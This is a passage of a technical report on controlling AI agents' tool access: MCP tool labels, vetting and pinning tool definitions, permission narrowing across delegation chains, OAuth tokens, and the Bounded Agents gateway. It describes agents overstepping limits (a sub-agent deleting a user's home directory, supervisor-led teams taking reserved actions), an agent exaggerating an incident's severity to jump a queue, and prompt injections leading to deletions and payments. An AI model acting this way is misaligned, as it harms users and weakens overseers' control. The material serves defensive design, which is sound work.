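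A correct label has no effect if the host program ignores it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source host programs and developer kits in *When Neither Side Confirms*. In 39 of them, a "destructive" label made no difference to an ordinary tool call under the default settings. They also built a test server whose delete tool was correctly labelled, and the text the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete a second note. Across four developer kits, the models attempted that deletion 180 times, and every attempt succeeded.

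Some tools combine functions that need different labels. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, offered the same smart-home functions as eight tools, as a few broader ones, and as a single tool called `smart_home`. A label on `smart_home` would have to cover both reading a sensor and changing the door locks. With separate tools for reading and control, a company can allow the first and require approval for the second.

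Splitting tools this way doesn't have to make the agent less reliable. In tests of nine small models across nine subject areas, four tools worked best. With four tools, the models completed 16.4% more tasks than with eight to ten narrow tools, and 33.6% more than with a single tool.

### Changes after approval

Suppose a company approves a courier's `track_parcel` tool in March. By June the courier has added a tool for cancelling deliveries, added an argument for the customer's address to `track_parcel`, and changed the code behind `track_parcel` to store every query. The company can see the new tool and the new argument in the server's list of tools, but not the change to the code, because the name and description may stay the same.

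It is hard to say how often this happens. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so the study doesn't track changes to individual servers. Openly malicious descriptions may be rare. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious tool descriptions in one large registry, four of them demonstrations by researchers. However, a scan of descriptions can't find harmful code behind a harmless-looking description, and ordinary updates can also create unwanted access.

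The company can catch visible changes to a tool by storing a hash of its approved definition. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes the hash. The company computes it from the tool's name, description, arguments and labels at approval, and again whenever the host fetches the tool list. If the two hashes differ, the enforcement point blocks the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

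No published tests seem to measure how many harmful changes this catches or how many harmless ones it delays. MCPProxy, which makes a proxy for MCP servers, describes a related alert for changed labels, but only as planned work. The case for hashes therefore rests on how they work, not on measured results. The review time is easier to estimate. If each of 120 tools changes its definition twice a year and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 40 hours a year, and many of the changes will only be spelling corrections.

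For software that runs on the company's own machines, fixing the version also keeps the code the same, but the company then has to approve security updates before it gets them. The provider of a remote server can change the code at any time, so the company can only limit the damage by restricting the data and credentials the server receives.

### Reviewed registries

A company can also limit discovery to a registry of reviewed servers. A listing in the official MCP registry is weak evidence of quality. When Trofimov and Novikov contacted the 9,234 remote servers listed there, only 4,838 returned any tools, and most of the rest failed to connect. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools in the registry have no confirmation step on the server itself.

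Curating servers seems to help. In a curated sample of servers, 41.5% of the tools had no labels, compared with 58.8% in the random sample. Curators may simply pick servers whose authors were already careful, but a company that uses the registry benefits either way.

Reviewers could start with servers published by registered companies, which in Stein's data account for 45 million of 78 million downloads but only 8,469 of the 177,436 tools, less than 5%. At ten minutes per tool, reviewing them would take about 1,400 hours, compared with nearly 30,000 for all the tools. Tools from registered companies still need review, because action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads in this group.

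### Asking about unknown tools, or refusing them

For tools that nobody has reviewed, the enforcement point can ask a person or refuse the call. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect of stricter defaults by pairing 269 destructive tools with 25 popular open-source applications. They also paired the applications with tools that their scanner had wrongly flagged as destructive.

| Default | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools refused | Harmless tools that prompt the user |
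|---|---|---|---|
| As the software works now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| The application asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| The server refuses unless it gets a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Asking the user whenever a tool has no reassuring label closes most of the gap, but it would also trigger prompts for more than four fifths of the harmless tools in the sample. The percentages count pairs of tools and applications rather than calls, so a popular tool could cause far more interruptions than the table shows. The benefit also depends on whether people read the prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

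The last row has such a high refusal rate because most applications can't pass a server's question on to the user. The server would needlessly refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the application, because it can't detect that approval.

These are calculations from source code, so they don't show how users would react. The 5.4% is probably too low, because the scanner missed many destructive tools. The figure is at least 10.6% when those tools are included and all 41 hosts and developer kits are counted.

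### What an unknown tool can safely do

Refusing every unknown tool (default-deny) is the safest rule, but it defeats the purpose of discovery. If an agent finds a useful tool but can't call it until next week's review, it is no better off in the meantime than an agent with a fixed list. This is a serious drawback, which a company can partly address with a restricted trial tier.

The rule for this tier should depend on facts that the company controls, so that a false label can't loosen it. For example, an unknown tool may run if:

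- the call contains no private data
- the tool gets no company credential
- any code that comes with it runs in a sandbox
- the agent can't change or send anything for the rest of the session without approval
- the agent has made fewer than 20 calls to the tool that day

Suppose a customer asks about a parcel sent with a courier that the company has never used. The agent finds the courier's tracking tool and calls it with only the tracking number. If the tool's description is a lie, the company has exposed only that number. The tool's reply might still contain an injected instruction, so the agent can no longer act unsupervised for the rest of the session. If the agent finds an unknown payment tool instead, the enforcement point holds the call for a person to review.

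The trial tier keeps discovery useful for looking things up, but much less useful for taking action. Perception and reasoning tools make up 64% of the published tools in Stein's study. That is an upper limit on the share the tier could cover, because many of these tools need private data. The loss seems acceptable in most businesses, since a shop, for example, rarely has to pay someone through a new provider within the next minute.

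There seems to be no published test of such a tier. The nearest example in wide use is the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, which about 17% of the server's users turn on, according to the protocol's maintainers. Some people therefore accept a restricted setting, but the figure doesn't measure whether it prevents harm.

Even after a clean trial, a person should review a tool before it gets more access. A tool that fails nearly 10% of the time could still complete thirty calls without a problem, and a malicious author can make a tool behave well until the trial ends. The trial can still show whether the tool is useful.

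### Where reliable labels come from

Policy-as-code is only as reliable as the tool labels it reads, and a wrong label can affect as many agents as a faulty shared rule. Suppose 30 of the company's 120 tools are destructive and 5.4% of those are wrongly marked as safe. All 40 agents might then be able to call one or two destructive tools without approval.

The company should therefore keep its own labels and use those from the tool's author only as a starting point. Guessing labels from tool names and descriptions works badly. Yao and colleagues built a scanner that looks for telltale verbs, labels and phrases, and it missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories they checked in full.

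Language models that read the code did much better. Two people labelled a sample of the same tools without seeing the models' answers. They felt sure about 56 tools, and the models' labels matched theirs on 51. On the other five, the model labelled the tool destructive when the people thought it harmless, which is the safer error. But this method needs the source code, and the operator of a remote server may not publish it.

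Wrongly marking a tool as read-only may let an agent delete a database, which is much worse than the unnecessary approval prompts caused by wrongly marking one as destructive. Reviewers with little time should therefore check the labels that loosen a rule ("only reads", "inside", "reversible") and accept the cautious ones as they are. None of those three labels is accurate for a tool that controls a browser, so the company has to write separate rules for what the agent may do with it.

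## Chains of agents that pass work to one another

An agent can call another agent much as it calls a tool. Suppose a manager at the online shop asks a coordinating agent to send the operations team a report on the week's late deliveries. The coordinator asks a research agent for the figures, writes the report, and asks a mail agent to send it. The manager and the three agents form a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which a task and the authority to do it pass.

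If the research and mail agents each log in to the shop's systems with an account of their own, the steps look like this:

| Step | Whose authority | What the agent has to do | What the receiver can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager asks the coordinator | The manager's | Report late deliveries to the operations team | The manager has logged in |
| Research agent queries the order database | Its own account's | Read this week's deliveries | The account may read deliveries |
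| Mail agent calls the mail service | Its own account's | Send the report to the operations team | The account may send email |

Only the first step involves the manager's login. The mail service can't verify that anyone asked for the email, that this person had the right to ask, or that the report is going to the right people. Surapani and colleagues describe how this context disappears when the coordinator summarises the task and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

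### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

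The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and had no way to specify which it was using for a particular file.

The obvious fixes worked badly. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people with legitimate access to it. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose which of their two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

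A company can easily recreate the problem with a shared service account, a single login used by several programs. Suppose the shop's agents share an account that can read orders and payroll and send email. An employee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks the coordinator for a pay comparison. The research agent fetches the figures, and the database accepts the request because the account is valid. This can happen without an attacker, and the database's log shows only the shared account.

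An attacker can use the same arrangement to steal money. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a coordinator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a hidden request for a payment, and the coordinator passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

In his Help Net Security interview, Thakker advises giving every agent its own identity. If an agent is working for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. The employee's pay comparison would then fail, and the log would contain both names.

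### The narrowing rule

The same idea can apply at every handoff. If *H* is the set of permissions the delegator holds and *N* is the set the subtask needs, the delegate's permissions *G* should satisfy

*G* ⊆ *H* ∩ *N*

The delegate gets nothing that the delegator lacks and nothing that the subtask doesn't need. For the delivery report, the sets might be:

| Who | Permissions available from the delegator | Permissions the task needs | Permissions granted |
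|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Read orders, deliveries and payroll; issue refunds; email anyone | Read orders and deliveries; email staff | Read orders and deliveries; email staff |
| Research agent | Read orders and deliveries; email staff | Read orders and deliveries | Read orders and deliveries |
| Mail agent | Read orders and deliveries; email staff | Email staff | Email staff |

If the research agent also requests supplier contracts, the rule blocks it, because the coordinator can't pass on access it doesn't have. If a delivery note contains an instruction to email the order list to an outsider, no agent in the chain has permission to send that email.

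*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 that shows what the rule can prevent. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, but a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system. A sub-agent with access to only the project directory could still have deleted the project, but not the rest of the home directory.

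Under this rule, the coordinator must hold the permission to send email in order to pass it on, even though it never sends email itself. It therefore holds every permission that any agent below it needs, which makes it the most valuable agent to hijack. A company can reduce this risk by letting the coordinator assign a permission without being able to use it.

### Credentials for a chain

OAuth token exchange can keep the manager's identity attached to the task. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program gets a new access token from an authorisation server, including a token for acting on someone else's behalf. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token, and the server issues a token that names the agent and the user separately (*AI Identity*, 2026). The order database can then verify that the research agent is acting for the manager.

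If the research agent passes work to a fourth agent, the next token can list the research agent as an earlier participant. But according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), services may use that history only as information, and the standard doesn't define how to validate the path over several exchanges. The draft proposes ways to validate it.

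Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that scopes narrow along the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can request, and may receive, a wider scope than an earlier agent held. A server could refuse such a request, but it first has to determine which scope is wider, which is hard when one service calls a permission "mail.send" and another calls it "messages:write". *AI Identity* gives the lack of a shared vocabulary as one reason services can't make this comparison automatically.

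Other credentials, such as macaroons, a 2014 design, let the holder narrow what they permit. A macaroon carries conditions such as an expiry time or a permitted recipient, and a holder can add conditions but can't remove them. The coordinator could add "staff only, once, before noon" and pass the macaroon to the mail agent. In OAuth, according to *AIP* (2026), only the authorisation server can narrow a token, so each reduction requires a request to that server.

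*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a similar credential, a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the limits on their arguments. An agent can derive a token with equal or narrower permissions, and an enforcement point can verify the chain, both offline. The proposal was still an individual draft in June 2026, so a company can't expect the services it uses to accept these tokens.

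None of these credentials records why the manager wanted the report. A token can limit the mail agent to staff addresses, but the agent could still send the operations team a list of customers' complaints instead of the delivery figures. *SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes a token with an extra field for the task's purpose. A person or program would still have to judge whether an email fits that purpose.

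### Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents a system that applies the narrowing rule in a gateway outside the model. When a session starts, the gateway creates a signed record of the task's purpose, its permissions, and its limits, including limits on spending. At each handoff, the gateway gives the delegate only the permissions that the delegator has and the delegate's role allows, so no agent has to choose which permissions to pass on. Bans on combinations of actions accumulate along the chain, and no agent can remove them.

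Before each call, the gateway checks that:

- the caller has a verified identity in the chain
- the call is within its permissions and remaining limits, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination
- the call belongs to this task and this version of the rules
- a call with a high impact has a single-use approval for that exact action
- the gateway can record the call in the log
- the call fits the declared purpose

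The check for combinations uses the history of the whole session. If the research agent has read confidential records, the gateway can stop the mail agent from sending an outside email, even though neither agent holds both permissions. An attacker could still avoid this check by splitting the read and the email between two sessions.

Muruaga measured the effect on task completion with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo. In one setting, the gateway refused every call that needed approval. In the other, a simulated person approved calls that had failed only the approval check. The figures are averages over three runs.

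| Environment | No enforcement | Enforced, approvals refused | Enforced, approvals granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Bank | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel agency | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all cases, enforcement reduced completion by 13.9 percentage points without approvals and 8.6 with them. Most of the loss therefore came from the other checks, and approving requests quickly and generously wouldn't recover it.

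The protection was strong against data theft and weaker against other attacks. Muruaga simulated a hijacked model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The success rate of data theft fell to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the environment. For attacks that changed something, such as adding a calendar event, it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a type of action that the user's task also involved. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks that did direct harm, because a single permitted call was enough to cause it.

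The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, data theft rose from zero to 39.9%.

Muruaga also compared Bounded Agents with Progent, which checks each call against rules for the task. Both used the same model, and Progent's rules were written by hand. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, Progent completed 59.7% of the bank tasks and 88.5% of the workspace tasks, while Bounded Agents completed 58.8% and 86.7% with approvals granted. The weighted difference was 1.6 points in Progent's favour, within the 2-point margin Muruaga had set in advance for calling the two equivalent. The comparison used an older version of Progent, without the solver that detects when new rules add permissions, and Muruaga didn't publish the files from the Progent runs.

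None of these completion figures comes from a chain of agents. Muruaga tested delegation separately, in 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight handoffs. The gateway allowed the 23 actions it should have allowed and refused the other 76. This is decent evidence that the program implements its rules correctly, but the scenarios don't measure how often narrowing permissions would leave a real sub-agent without something it needs.

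### Who should do the narrowing

Xu and colleagues measured task completion in chains, using a benchmark of 600 ordinary office tasks with no attacker. Each task includes work the user wants done and actions the user has reserved for themselves. For example, an agent may be asked to prepare a batch of payments without sending any. They tested five models, alone and in teams.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
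|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Agents working as peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors directing workers | 97.1% | 11.7% |

Supervisors helped the teams finish more work but also led them to take reserved actions far more often. The teams did so in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and in 19.8% with three.

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, more than seven in ten losses of the user's limits occurred at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the request. Extra levels mainly gave the team more chances to act on a request that had already lost its limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead illustrates gradual loss with a calculation in which each handoff loses 3% of the user's intent, so a chain of five agents loses about 14%.

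Xu and colleagues then tested two defences. One has a separate model turn the user's original request into rules before the work starts, and checks every call against them. The other starts with the same rules but lets each delegating agent narrow them before passing them on.

| Defence | Needed calls blocked | Largest change in tasks completed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the original request | At most 3.5% | 4.5 points | 6.6–19.3% |
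| Narrow at each handoff | Up to 54.5% | 36.3 points | 16.2–42.0% |

The ranges cover the five models and a mixed team, six configurations in all. Narrowing at each handoff prevented every reserved action, while the check against the original request let a few through. But narrowing also greatly reduced completion, because the delegating agents couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need. The check against the original request reduced completion by only 1.6 points on average across the configurations.

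That figure is probably too favourable, because the test automatically approved every call that needed confirmation. A real user would sometimes be away or refuse. The tasks also stated their limits explicitly, which many requests don't. Still, the gap between 4.5 and 36.3 points is large enough that a deployer shouldn't let the agents choose each other's permissions.

This argument counts against one way of applying the narrowing rule, not the rule itself. The overlap *H* ∩ *N* is a safe upper limit only if someone estimates *N* well. The shop could set *N* from fixed roles, as Bounded Agents does, and use the manager's original request to set the limit for the whole chain. Nobody seems to have measured how many tasks a chain completes with that combination.

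### One set of rules for the whole chain

Writing permission rules as code becomes more useful in a chain because no single agent's settings describe what the chain can do. The settings of the research agent and the mail agent, and what the coordinator passes between them, determine whether a delivery record can reach an outsider. If a different team maintains each of the three agents, there may be nobody who has read all the settings.

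With shared rules, the shop can test the whole chain. One test could send a request to summarise invoices through the coordinator and the finance agent, and confirm that the policy engine refuses a payment. The shop can rerun the test whenever an agent gets a new permission. Testing each agent separately would miss the fault, because the finance agent is supposed to make payments when the request allows them.

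The enforcement point needs enough information to apply such a rule. Surapani and colleagues report that a check inside the program that runs the agents can follow the chain fairly well, but only within that program. A gateway can follow the chain if the tokens record it, while the service at the end often receives only the last credential. The shop therefore has to send the original user, the task and the current agent with each request so that its central rules can tell requests apart.

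The same information lets an investigator reconstruct an incident. If the operations team receives a file it shouldn't have, the investigator needs records from the coordinator, the research agent, the database, the mail agent and the mail service. If the coordinator handled 40 requests that hour and the agents share an account, matching the records by time may be guesswork. With a task number on every call, the investigator can find the matching records in one search. Bounded Agents also refuses any call it can't log, which keeps the record complete but stops all work when the log is unavailable.

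### Delay, unforeseen needs and misread refusals

The checks take almost no time. On a laptop, Muruaga measured a median of 0.015 milliseconds to narrow the permissions at a handoff and about 0.05 milliseconds to check a call, excluding network traffic. If a job had 12 handoffs and calls in total, and each needed a 50-millisecond trip to a remote server, the job would take 0.6 seconds longer, which is still short compared with the time the models take to write. As with a single agent, having a model write the rules and waiting for human approval probably cause far more delay.

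Unforeseen needs are a bigger problem. The research agent may discover halfway through that one courier's deliveries are in a separate system. If the coordinator has access to that system, the gateway can extend the research agent's permissions without exceeding the limit. Otherwise the request has to go back to the manager, who may not be available. Each extra level of agents delays the request further and adds an agent that might misstate what the research agent needs.

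Like a single agent, a coordinator can mistake a refusal for a fault and try again or look for wider permissions. It is more dangerous when a research agent can't open one courier's records and summarises only the rest. The coordinator may then report that this courier had no late deliveries, and nobody would have a reason to question it. The gateway can reduce this risk by sending the refusal and its reason directly to the coordinator, which then doesn't have to rely on another agent's summary to learn of it.

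### Temporary, narrow grants

When permissions cover one subtask and then expire, a stolen credential can do less damage and old access doesn't accumulate. But as Thakker points out in the Help Net Security interview, such permissions don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

Short-lived, narrow tokens only partly solve the speed and reliability problems of a chain. They make it easier to meet an unforeseen need, since a manager may grant an hour's access to the courier's system more readily than permanent access. But they add requests to the authorisation server, and when a token expires, a coordinator can mistake the resulting refusal for a fault. Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue. Surapani and colleagues expect this to lead to broad approvals that the system remembers, which would make access broad again.

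Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, doubts that companies can set permissions for each task, because assignments change hourly, much faster than permissions do. Kanchi's experiment suggests that a monitor could enforce the assignments instead. Two simulated agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and both had permission to change either incident. Without changing those permissions, the monitor blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident. Missed deadlines caused by such interference fell from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one.

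The monitor couldn't stop an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to jump the queue, because that change was within the agent's assignment. A shorter or narrower grant wouldn't have stopped it either, since the agent needs permission to set that severity.

For the delivery report, the shop could give the research agent read access to all delivery records until the task ends, instead of one table for five minutes. The agent can't send anything out, so the extra access adds little risk and avoids most further access requests. The mail agent needs a tighter limit, such as one email to the operations team, because it performs the only step that the shop can't undo.
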